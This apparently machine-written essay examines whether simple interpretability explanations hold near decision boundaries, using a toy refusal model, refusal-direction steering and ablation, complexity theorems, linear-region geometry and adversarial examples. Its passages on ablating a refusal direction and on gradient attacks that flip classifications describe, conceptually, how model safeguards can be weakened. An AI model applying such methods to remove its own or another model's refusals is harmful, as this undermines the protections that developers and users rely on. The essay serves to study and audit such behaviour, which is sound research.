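# Interpretability Near Decision Boundaries

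## Decision boundaries, local explanations and the question at issue

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model gives the outputs it does. Its explanations are nearly always simpler than the model. One explanation may list the few words in a prompt that mattered most, while another may identify a single internal quantity that rises whenever a chatbot declines to answer. Such explanations tend to work well on clear cases. For example, if a chat model refuses to give a nerve agent recipe but helps with a soup recipe, "it refuses harmful requests" accounts for both responses.

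Other requests are less clear. A question about the chemistry of explosives may come from a student or from someone planning harm, and a model may refuse it on one attempt and answer it on the next. Explanations are most useful to developers and auditors on such inputs, because a small change of wording can decide whether a safeguard works. Whether short explanations still hold there is harder to answer than it looks, partly because the question combines several different claims.

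### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and assigns the input to the class with the highest logit. With two classes, the difference between the logits serves as a single *score*, and its sign determines the class. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. The *margin* of an input is how far its score is from zero.

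The meaning of "margin" varies between papers. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the boundary in the same way but uses "margin" only for the distance from an input to the boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists three quantities called "margin": a difference in outputs, a distance between inputs, and a distance between the network's internal representations. It is clearer to use "margin" only for the difference in outputs and to call the other two "distances".

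Close to the boundary, an input's distance from it is roughly the margin divided by the steepness of the score (the length of its gradient). *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses this estimate to study how storing weights at lower precision affects classifiers. The paper also explains why clear cases are stable. If the rounding shifts no logit by more than η, a correctly classified input with a margin above 2η keeps its label, but the label may change if the margin is smaller. An input with a large margin can still be close to the boundary where the score is steep, so a tiny change to the input can flip its label. This is how adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err) arise.

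Unlike a classifier, which picks from a list of classes, a chat model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token is chosen with some randomness, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, therefore treat refusal as a probability for each prompt. The decision boundary is then the set of prompts for which that probability is one half.

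The direct way to measure it is to give a model the same prompt many times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave each of four small open models 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts produced replies with different labels.

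Another method takes less computation because it uses only how the reply would begin. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of the tokens that a given model tends to open its refusals with, and take the log-odds of the total P, log(P / (1 − P)). The log-odds are zero when P is one half, so they work as a score in the same sense as a classifier's.

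Both measurements have weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues show a reply that opens with a refusal and then outlines the forbidden steps. Repeated sampling requires deciding how to count partial answers, and the choice matters a good deal. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict their own refusals. The measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points depending on whether partial refusals counted as refusals.

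The model's boundary also differs from the one its developer wanted. López-Ávila and colleagues specify the intended boundary with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in intent, where the model should refuse one and answer the other. The mismatch causes two kinds of error, which *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) places on either side of a "safety decision boundary". *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

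### A worked example

Suppose that a model's refusals depend on two properties of a request, each running from 0 to 1: its harmfulness h, and the amount of benign context c, such as a stated medical or teaching purpose. Let the score be

s = 8h − 6hc − 3

and let the refusal probability be the logistic function of the score, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The term 8h pushes harmful requests towards refusal. The term −6hc lets context pull them back, but only in so far as the request is harmful, since a harmless request needs no excuse. No real model is this simple. The advantage of the toy is that a reader can check every number by hand.

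| Request | h | c | Score | Refusal | Slope of refusal in c | Refusal according to s = 8h − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 1 | 0 | 5 | 99% | −0.04 | 99% |
| Harmful, with context | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 63% | −1.1 | 97% |
| The same, more context | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.44 | 39% | −1.1 | 97% |
| Plainly harmless | 0.1 | 0.6 | −2.56 | 7% | −0.04 | 10% |

Context has almost no effect on the plainly harmful request. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers its refusal probability by about half a percentage point, while the same increase lowers it by 12 points for the request at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6. That second request is about 0.08 from the boundary by the gradient estimate. For the plainly harmful request, the estimate is 0.5 but the true distance is 0.59, so the formula is better suited to requests near the boundary.

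The last column gives the predictions of the explanation "it refuses what is harmful", which uses only h. They are exactly right for the plainly harmful request and nearly right for the harmless one, but at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6 the prediction is 97 per cent and the true figure is 63 per cent.

The story leaves out the term 6hc everywhere, not just near the boundary. Far from the boundary, the logistic curve is flat, so the omission barely changes the probability. At h = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, the story's score is off by 1.2, but its probability is off by less than two percentage points. Near the boundary, the curve is steepest, so the same kind of omission noticeably changes the probability. Context affects the score more for the plainly harmful request (a slope of −6) than for the borderline one (−4.8), but the order reverses when effects are measured in probabilities.

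The full rule still has only three terms. A one-factor explanation can therefore fail badly near a boundary even when a complete account of the behaviour fits on one line. The failure of a local explanation does not prove that the behaviour is incompressible, because the explanation may be missing a term.

### Boundaries between prompts and boundaries between activations

Real prompts do not vary smoothly, as h and c do in the example. No prompt lies halfway between two wordings, and there may be none that a given model refuses exactly half the time. Gondil reports that, of 300 requests, at most one per model had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent, and reads this as a sign of sharp transitions. That reading is doubtful because each request had three wordings with one reply to each, so the rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. For prompts, a boundary in practice means a set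 of close neighbours that fall on opposite sides.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an *activation* as the vector of numbers that a model holds at a given layer and token position. The activations at one position across layers form the *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Because activations are continuous, an experimenter can blend those of two prompts in any proportion and find where the output switches.

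Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this with models of up to 7 billion parameters. When the two prompts were dissimilar, the output barely changed near either end of the blend but changed sharply in between. They call the areas of little change *stable regions*. These are much larger than *linear regions*, the sets of inputs on which a piecewise linear network applies a single linear formula. Along a path that seemed to cross only one border between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign, so the exact formula can change many times while the behaviour barely changes.

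A boundary in activation space may be one that no prompt can reach. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that adding a typical steering vector to a model's activations almost surely leads to a point that no prompt produces. Their proof starts from the fact that a model accepts only a finite number of prompts, which leaves most of activation space empty. The proof concerns exact matches, so it leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough to get the same answer. It is still a good reason not to treat a boundary found by changing activations directly as a boundary between prompts.

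### Local explanations

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines a *local explanation* as a rule that predicts a model's response near one input. *Fidelity* is how closely those predictions match the model's actual response. The simplest such rule is the tangent, which starts from the output at that input and adds the gradient times the change in the input. Many local explanations are *feature attributions*, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

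The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, records the model's output for each altered version, gives more weight to versions close to the original, and fits a linear formula limited to a fixed number of words. More generally, it chooses the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g against the model f in a neighbourhood π, and Ω is the complexity of g. Lower complexity usually reduces accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

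Being near a boundary does not by itself create that problem. In the worked example, the tangent to the score at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6 is 0.52 + 4.4(h − 0.8) − 4.8(c − 0.6). It has two weights, and it also works on the other side of the boundary. At h = 0.7 and c = 0.7, it gives a refusal probability of 40 per cent, while the true probability is 42 per cent.

High fidelity can be easy to achieve on a clear case. Near a plainly harmful request, the rule "always refuse" is almost perfect but doesn't show what would change the outcome. *ReasonX* (2026), which explains classifiers with decision trees, found a similar problem. When the sampled neighbourhood did not cross the boundary, the local tree could have high fidelity and still yield no contrastive rule, meaning a rule for getting a different result. *ABLE* (2025) argues that methods like LIME sample too close to the input and can miss the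 boundary altogether, so it fits the explanation to pairs of points that lie just on opposite sides of the boundary. More encouragingly, *ReasonX* found that the part of the boundary near one input often fits a simpler tree than the whole boundary does.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe detects correlation, so the information may be present even if the model doesn't use it.

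A *refusal direction* is a direction in activation space along which shifting the activations changes how often a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues compute it by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and they argue that a single such direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models. *Steering* adds the direction to the activations. *Ablation* removes the component along it, so for a direction r of length one, each activation x becomes x − r(r·x). *Activation Flow* (2026) cites earlier findings that vectors which change a behaviour may classify it badly.

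The worked example shows how such a direction can mislead. Plainly harmful prompts (h = 1, c = 0) and plainly harmless ones (h = 0, c = 0) differ on average by one unit of h and not at all in c. Adding this difference to a harmless prompt produces 99 per cent refusal. Ablating that direction sets h to zero and reduces refusal to 5 per cent for every prompt. Both interventions succeed, but neither shows that context matters.

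*Activation patching* replaces part of one prompt's activations with those from another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the activations, and pasting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The method finds only what differs between the two prompts. Its results also depend on the margin. In the worked example, pasting c = 0 into the request at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6 raises refusal from 63 to 97 per cent, while the same patch at h = 1 and c = 0.2 raises it from 98 to 99 per cent.

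A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation from a few active components, chosen from a very large set. Each component is called a *latent*, and many latents match a concept that people can name. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, which then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

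### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that simple explanations break down near boundaries can mean that explanations must be *longer* there, so that the shortest explanation within a given error tolerance grows as the margin shrinks. In the worked example, it grows from one factor to two and then stops, because the full rule covers every input. Establishing the claim in general requires showing that no short explanation works, which is much harder than showing that a particular one failed. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, but this result alone does not show that those inputs are near a boundary.

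A more modest claim is that explanations *of fixed length* are less accurate near boundaries. This is easier to test, by holding the number of words, latents or directions constant and comparing the error at large and small margins. In that comparison, the one-factor story's error rises from zero to 34 points. Refitting the story to the borderline request, with h still its only factor, would correct the prediction for that request but would not account for the 12-point drop when c rises by 0.1. A story with c as its only factor could account for that drop, but not for the 11-point drop when h falls by 0.1.

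Finally, an explanation that is valid on one side of the boundary may fail to *carry over* to the other. "Context makes no difference" is true around the plainly harmful request but false at h = 1 and c = 0.9, where the refusal probability is 40 per cent. The "instability" measure in *ExplainReduce* (2025) is well suited to testing for this failure. It is the average error of a local explanation on the nearest neighbours of the input it was made for, and an experimenter could average over only the neighbours across the boundary.

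An explanation that works on one side of a decision boundary can fail to carry over to the other, even when both the explanation and the boundary are simple. For example, a service might block every prompt containing a listed word and pass the rest to a chat model. "It contained a listed word" fully explains why each blocked prompt was blocked, including those close to the boundary, but it doesn't help explain what the chat model writes in response to the prompts that pass.

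## What mathematics and geometry say about complexity near a boundary

The claim about explanations of fixed length is the easiest of the claims just described to support mathematically. A few lines of algebra show that a close approximation to a model can mispredict its outcome only near the boundary. It is harder to determine whether explanations must also be longer there, and most of the relevant theorems and measurements provide only indirect evidence.

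### Where a close approximation can be wrong

Let s(x) be a model's true score for the input x, with the outcome changing at zero, and let g(x) be the score that a simple explanation predicts. Suppose the two never differ by more than d. If they imply different outcomes for some input, zero must lie between them, so the true score is at least as close to zero as it is to g(x):

|s(x)| ≤ |s(x) − g(x)| ≤ d

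Every mistaken prediction is therefore on an input whose margin is at most d. If the score is the log-odds of refusal and d is 0.5, all the mistakes are on requests with a refusal probability between 38 and 62 per cent. The rule for rounded weights in the previous section follows from the same argument, because if two logits each shift by at most η, their difference changes by at most 2η.

The argument holds whatever causes the approximation's errors. Adding random noise of up to 0.5 to the score would give the same band. Any decent approximation's mistakes would cluster near the boundary, so finding this pattern in an explanation is not yet evidence that the model does something more complicated there. Comparing the errors in the score itself at small and large margins is more informative. If they are the same size, the model is no harder to approximate near the boundary, but an error there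 is more likely to change the decision.

The inequality also gives a minimum size for an explanation's error when it predicts the wrong outcome. If an explanation predicts compliance for a request that the model refuses 99 per cent of the time, its score must be off by at least 4.6 in log-odds. An error that large can't be dismissed as a close call and suggests that the explanation is missing a factor.

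This premise is hard to meet because d has to hold for every input. In the worked example from the previous section, the explanation "it refuses what is harmful" gives the score 8h − 3, which differs from the true score by 6hc. This gap can reach 6, but the true score only runs from −3 to 5, so the band includes every input. The best score that uses h alone is 5h − 3, halfway between the true scores at c = 0 and c = 1. It is off by at most 3, so mistakes could occur anywhere between refusal probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent. In fact they occur between 14 and 86 per cent. With an explanation this coarse, most of the requests that anyone would want explained are near the boundary.

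Auditors usually know an explanation's average error on a sample, but not its largest error. If the average gap between the two scores is e, the share of inputs with a wrong prediction and a margin above t is at most e/t, because each such input adds more than t to the total gap. An average gap of 0.05 therefore allows up to 10 per cent of inputs to have a wrong prediction and a margin above 0.5, which is far from any boundary.

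### Measuring the length of an explanation

The error band concerns accuracy at a given length. To treat length itself, Rao uses *Kolmogorov complexity* in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes it. Both the model f and the explanation g are functions from inputs to outputs, so both have a complexity. Two definitions follow:

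- The *explanation error* ε(k) is the smallest error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve.
- The *explanation complexity* κ(δ) is the smallest complexity that brings the error down to δ or less.

The error can be an average over some distribution of inputs or the worst case over all inputs. The two definitions describe the same trade-off, since ε(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ). An explanation that is correct on every input needs the full K(f) bits.

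In these terms, the claim that explanations must be longer near a boundary means that κ(δ) grows as the inputs are restricted to smaller margins. Rao's theorems, however, do not involve the margin. The central one, the *Complexity Gap Theorem*, is the exact form of the result mentioned earlier. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. That contradicts the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f.

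An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong on some input, but that input need not be near a decision boundary. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request unless the prompt contains a password of 40 random characters from an alphabet of 64. The password takes 240 bits to write down, so an explanation that omits it is simpler than the model, but wrong about harmful requests that contain the password. The model may answer these requests with near certainty, which gives them a large margin, even though changing one character of the password would bring back the refusal.

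Rao also considers functions that assign yes or no at random to every string of n bits. According to the paper, any explanation of such a function must get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong unless it is nearly as long as the full table of 2ⁿ answers. The proof supports this only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. Beyond that, there are too many possible explanations for its probability bound to rule them all out. The weaker result would still limit interpretability near a boundary if a model's answers there were as patternless as coin flips. Rao suggests that AI systems may resemble random functions in some regions, but gives no evidence that this happens near decision boundaries.

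### Are local explanations cheap?

A local explanation only has to cover a small neighbourhood, so it seems that it should be short. Theorem 3.15 in *The Limits of AI Explainability* applies to functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. According to the theorem, a local explanation that covers a ball of radius r around the input with error at most δ has complexity on the order of log(Lr/δ). This grows only logarithmically with r and does not depend on the number of input dimensions, whereas the paper's bound for explaining the function everywhere grows exponentially with that number.

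The proof is sound for a ball so small that Lr is at most the tolerance δ. The output then changes by no more than δ, so a single constant is a good enough explanation. (The formula gives zero or fewer bits in this case, although storing the constant takes some.) For a larger ball, the proof divides the space into sub-balls of radius δ/L and gives each its own constant. It counts the bits needed to write down L, r and δ, but not the bits needed to store the constants. In n dimensions there are about (Lr/δ)^n constants, which is about a million when n is ten and Lr is four times δ.

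Some functions need a long program, however cleverly it is written. If we divide the ball into cells a little wider than 2δ/L, we can construct functions that have either a bump or a dip in each cell. Two functions that differ in even one cell are more than 2δ apart at that cell's centre, so no explanation can be within δ of both. With N cells there are 2^N such functions, each needing a different program. There are too few short programs to cover them all, so some need about N bits, and N grows exponentially with the dimension. Other functions can have much shorter programs. A linear function, for example, needs only one weight per input, however large the ball is.

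The sound part of the theorem explains why clear cases are easy. Suppose the tolerance in the worked example is five percentage points of refusal probability. For the plainly harmful request (h = 1, c = 0), a constant approximation stays within the tolerance until c rises by 0.36. For the borderline request (h = 0.8, c = 0.6), it fails after a rise of only 0.04. A constant is the simplest possible explanation, and it holds over a range about eight times as wide in the clear case. This does not rule out using a tangent as the explanation near the boundary.

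Rao also claims a lower bound, under which any short explanation of a function whose rate of change is at most L has a substantial error. But the proof treats L as a minimum rate of change. A constant function meets the condition for every L, and a single number describes it exactly.

### The theorem about regulation

Theorem 4.6 of the same paper states that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao infers that regulators must limit model complexity, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

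The proof starts with a model too complex for any human-readable explanation to match exactly. The worst-case error of any such explanation is therefore at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output. The proof includes the claim that this lower bound exceeds any negligible level once the model is complex enough, but the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. If the outputs are "refuse" and "comply" and a mistake counts as 1, the bound is 1 however complex the model is. An explanation that is wrong about one prompt in a million then has a worst-case error of 1 but an average error of one millionth. If the outputs are probabilities, which can differ by arbitrarily little, the bound is zero.

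The theorem therefore rules out perfect agreement between a complex model and a simple explanation, but not a very small average error. A regulator could still require explanations to be correct on 99 per cent of a specified set of prompts. As the paper notes elsewhere, this rule is feasible for a given model if the permitted complexity is at least κ(δ). No general method can compute κ(δ), because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so a regulator would have to estimate it by fitting explanations and measuring their accuracy.

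A more practical proposal in *The Limits of AI Explainability* is to set separate requirements for each purpose, with their own set of inputs and tolerance for error. Prompts near the refusal threshold could form one such set, so that good results on thousands of easy prompts could not make up for poor results on the difficult ones.

### Networks made of linear pieces

Many researchers measure the complexity of trained networks by counting linear regions. A common building block of neural networks is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through the ReLU. The neuron is on where the total is positive and off where it is negative. The points where the total is zero form a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a flat sheet in any number of dimensions.

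As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network computes a single formula:

f(x) = A x + b

Here x is the list of inputs, A is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. All inputs in one linear region share the same A and b. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) has one input, two neurons and three linear regions. Its formula is 0 below x = 0, x between 0 and 1, and 2 − x above 1.

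In a classifier, A has one row for each class, and subtracting one row from another gives the weights for the difference between the two classes' scores. This difference is linear within a region, so any part of the decision boundary that crosses the region is flat. A tangent explains the difference exactly as far as the region's edge. Small regions near the decision boundary would therefore be a reason to expect linear explanations to be less reliable there.

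The number of regions could in principle be enormous, since every neuron might split every existing region. But Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, networks had about one region per neuron at the start of training and stayed close to that through 20 passes over the data.

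### Regions that move during training

An average along a line can stay the same while the regions move from one place to another. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for such movement by measuring *local complexity*, the number of neuron hyperplanes that cross a small neighbourhood of an input. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to each other, and take a small step (usually 0.005) forwards and backwards along each. This gives 50 corner points around the input.
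2. Pass the corner points through the network one layer at a time.
3. At each layer, count the neurons that are on for some corners and off for others. The hyperplane of each such neuron cuts through the neighbourhood.
4. Add up the counts for all layers.

The count is approximate, because each layer distorts the neighbourhood before passing it on. Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for steps below about 0.014. They also compared the method with an exact count of regions at 20 stages of a small network's training, and the two counts followed similar curves.

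In most of their experiments, local complexity around the data fell at first, rose while the network fit its training examples, and then fell again. They call the final fall *region migration*. They observed it in a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, in convolutional networks trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and in ResNet18, a deeper image classifier. It coincided with greater resistance to adversarial examples. ResNet18 began to resist them after about 10,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, and after 200,000 steps it classified them almost as accurately as ordinary images.

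Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space to find out where the regions went. Late in the training of one MNIST network, two slices close to the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same area away from the boundary contained 33,273 and 32,018. The density was thus about three times as high near the boundary. If the regions have similar shapes, those near the boundary are a little over half as wide, so a tangent stays exact for a little over half the distance within the slice.

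This is the most direct geometric evidence that networks are more complicated near their boundaries, but it has limits. The gathering at the boundary appears only in the slices, which are two-dimensional cuts through a 784-dimensional space. The measurements in the full space show regions leaving the data but not where they go. The result also depends on the network's design. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each neuron's input using averages over a batch of examples, weakened or removed the migration. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalization on the full ImageNet photo dataset, local complexity kept rising.

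A plausible reason that regions gather at the boundary is that a classifier's output has to change quickly there, and approximating a sharp bend takes more linear pieces than approximating a flat stretch. Humayun and colleagues offer this reasoning but have no theory of why the regions move there so late in training. In their MNIST network, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps, or some 2,000 passes through its small training set. Hanin and Rolnick studied 20 passes, which may have been too few to show it.

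### Later evidence on region migration

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) counts how many times a neuron switches on or off along straight lines between held-out data points, which avoids relying on two-dimensional pictures. In networks trained on a breast cancer dataset, training reduced the count between points of the same class and increased it between points of different classes. A line between classes has to cross the decision boundary if the network classifies both ends correctly, so the finding fits region migration. However, the totals do not show how close the switches are to the boundary.

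Özkan and Hirsch also point out that a switch need not affect the output, because neurons in later layers may block it. They prove that such hidden switches are very rare in wide networks with random weights. The proof does not extend to trained networks, where counting switches might overstate how often the output's formula changes.

Patel and Montúfar (2025) also replicated the late fall in complexity near the data. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, they formally define local complexity as the expected density of region borders around each input, averaged over the data, when slight random noise is added to the biases. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, this density fell late in training, and so did the average steepness of the output. They prove that a low density of borders limits the steepness, up to several correction terms. When a network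 is flat around typical inputs, a constant explanation holds a long way from them, as in the sound case of Theorem 3.15. Because the measure averages over the data, it gives little information about inputs at the boundary, and Patel and Montúfar leave open how training causes the fall.

One possible cause is *massive activations*, a few values inside a network that are far larger than the rest. The distance from an activation vector x to a neuron's hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the neuron's weight vector, b its bias and ‖w‖ the length of w. If one entry of x is huge and its weight is not small relative to ‖w‖, the distance is large. For example, if w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the point (1, 1) lies on the hyperplane, but (100, 1) is about 70 units away.

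*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by setting the four or six largest activations to zero and recounting the hyperplanes near the data. For comparison, it did the same with randomly chosen activations.

| Network | Hyperplanes nearby, unaltered | Largest activations zeroed | Random activations zeroed |
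|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M, a language model | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

The contrast between the last two columns supports a causal role for the large activations. However, zeroing them also damaged the networks, so some of the increase may reflect general disruption. The small GPT's accuracy, for example, fell from 63 to 26 per cent. Migration does not guarantee robustness either. Fahradyan and colleagues report that even the unaltered Pythia kept only 7 per cent of its predictions under attack.

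For language models, this evidence supports only half of region migration. Hyperplanes move away from the data, but the experiments don't show them gathering at a boundary between outcomes, and none of the experiments involved refusal. The GPT model that Humayun and colleagues studied also uses a smooth relative of the ReLU, so it has no exact linear regions, and the number of neurons that change sign is only a rough substitute.

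### Generalization intervals

Counting regions treats all directions alike, although a model may be very sensitive to some changes and insensitive to others. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures each direction separately using the *generalization interval*, which is how far one can move from an input in a given direction before the predicted class changes. The paper proves that this interval is at least (m − δ)/J, where m is the margin, J is the total rate at which the class scores change in that direction, and δ bounds how far the network departs from its tangent along the way. This extends the earlier distance estimate, which considers only the steepest direction.

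Even for a borderline input, the distance to the boundary can vary greatly with direction. In the worked example, the request at h = 0.8 and c = 0.6 is 0.08 from the boundary in the steepest direction, but 0.42 away if harmfulness and context fall together so that their effects nearly cancel. Describing an input as "close to the boundary" is therefore incomplete without specifying which changes would take it across.

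In a fully connected MNIST network, the average interval grew from about 7 after one pass through the data to 11.5 after 50, in the paper's units. The intervals grew in directions to which the network was not very sensitive and shrank in the most sensitive directions. Training thus moved the boundary further away in most directions and closer in a few. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers, only 10 to 15 directions around an image had much effect on the network's internal representation.

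*Neural Expansion* also reports that the tangent stays accurate over longer distances after training. In the untrained MNIST network, it was a good approximation over distances of 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the direction. After training, the range was 0.4 in the most sensitive directions to 1.2 in the least sensitive. These results support linear explanations less than they seem to, because the test was lenient. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the true and predicted vectors, meaning that they had to point in nearly the same direction. Where the network hardly responds, the similarity stays high simply because neither vector moves much. The gain is smallest in the sensitive directions, which lead to the nearest boundary.

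These results are compatible with region migration, since both describe networks that become simpler around typical inputs, but they may not have the same cause. The MNIST network in *Neural Expansion* used batch normalization, which weakened migration in the earlier experiments. The sensitivity measurements start from correctly classified images, so they do not show whether sensitivity remains limited to a few directions at the boundary.

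Some examples in the paper suggest that the decision boundary can be irregular. When a straight line between two digits of the same class passed outside that class, the prediction often changed several times along the line. An explanation that describes a single crossing would not account for these changes.

### Do many pieces make a long explanation?

A higher density of regions near the boundary does not necessarily make an explanation longer, because the explanation often does not need a separate entry for each region. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, u, and gets its score by passing u through an increasing function with a thousand bends that equals zero at u = 0. The score has about a thousand linear pieces, which may crowd together near zero. Yet the boundary is the flat surface u = 0, and the rule "refuse if the weighted sum is positive" predicts every outcome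 without describing the bends, which are needed only to calculate the exact score.

A boundary with many crossings can also have a short description if the crossings follow a pattern. Hanin and Rolnick recall an earlier construction in which a network with 3n + 4 neurons computes a zigzag with 2ⁿ teeth. With n = 20, 64 neurons produce about a million teeth. If the outcome changes halfway up each side of a tooth, there are about two million boundary points. A list of tangents would be very long, but the Kolmogorov complexity is small because one short rule generates all the points. But slight noise in the weights destroys most of the teeth, so trained networks are unlikely to contain such regular patterns.

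Neighbouring regions in ordinary networks also share most of their structure. As Humayun and colleagues note, only one neuron changes state from one region to the next, so the new formula is a correction to the old one. Patel and Montúfar cite a 2022 proposal by Gamba and colleagues for a complexity measure that depends less on the exact number of regions. The stable regions found in language models also suggest relying less on that number.

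A small number of pieces also doesn't guarantee a short explanation. For a CIFAR-10 image, an exact linear explanation of the score between two classes has 3,072 weights, even if the image lies in a very large region. Knowing that only 10 to 15 directions matter would help, but each direction is a list of 3,072 numbers and may differ from one image to the next. In practice, the explanation is short only if the directions correspond to things people can name.

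The shape of the boundary matters more for linear explanations than the number of linear pieces. In the worked example, the score is smooth and has no linear pieces. At the end of the boundary where h = 0.375 and c = 0, a small change in harmfulness has 3.6 times as much effect on the score as an equal change in context. At the other end, where h = 1 and c = 0.83, it has half as much effect as the change in context. A linear explanation fitted at one end would therefore rank the two factors in the wrong order at the other, although the complete rule can be written on one line. To find out whether explanations of real networks must be longer near a boundary, researchers would need to fit explanations of increasing length at small and large margins and compare the errors, rather than only count regions.

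## Adversarial examples and the reliability of feature attributions

Researchers have fitted many explanations near decision boundaries, mostly for classifiers of images and tabular data. The numbers in these inputs can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can search directly for the nearest boundary. Adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a classifier err, lie just beyond that boundary. Even a linear model, which has an exact and simple explanation, can have adversarial examples, so their existence does not prove that simple explanations fail near boundaries.

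### How tiny changes add up

A linear model gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each of the n numbers in x. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The best attack moves every number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εna

where a is the average size of a weight. The fall grows with n, although no single change gets any larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2015 to explain why adversarial examples exist.

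A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.05 and the attacker changes every number by 0.03, the score falls by 4.6, which is enough to take a classifier from 99 per cent confidence to the boundary. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.08. An input can therefore have a large margin and withstand ordinary noise, yet lie very close to the boundary in one direction.

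The gradient predicts the effect of this attack exactly, so the attack doesn't show that the local explanation was wrong. But any ten of the 3,072 pixel values account for only 0.3 per cent of the fall, so a short explanation that lists the ten most important would miss almost everything that changed the label.

Deep networks are only roughly linear around an input. The *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step based on the gradient at the input, as if the network were exactly linear there. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within the permitted distance. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, point out that PGD usually works better, which indicates that the gradient at the original input often does not point to the nearest boundary.

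### Non-robust features and interference

The linear argument does not explain why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these patterns are *non-robust features*, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled the images with the network's wrong answers, and trained a network on the result. As Gorton and Lewis recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), the trained network behaved correctly on ordinary images, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. If this account is right, an attribution that looks like noise may accurately describe what the network uses.

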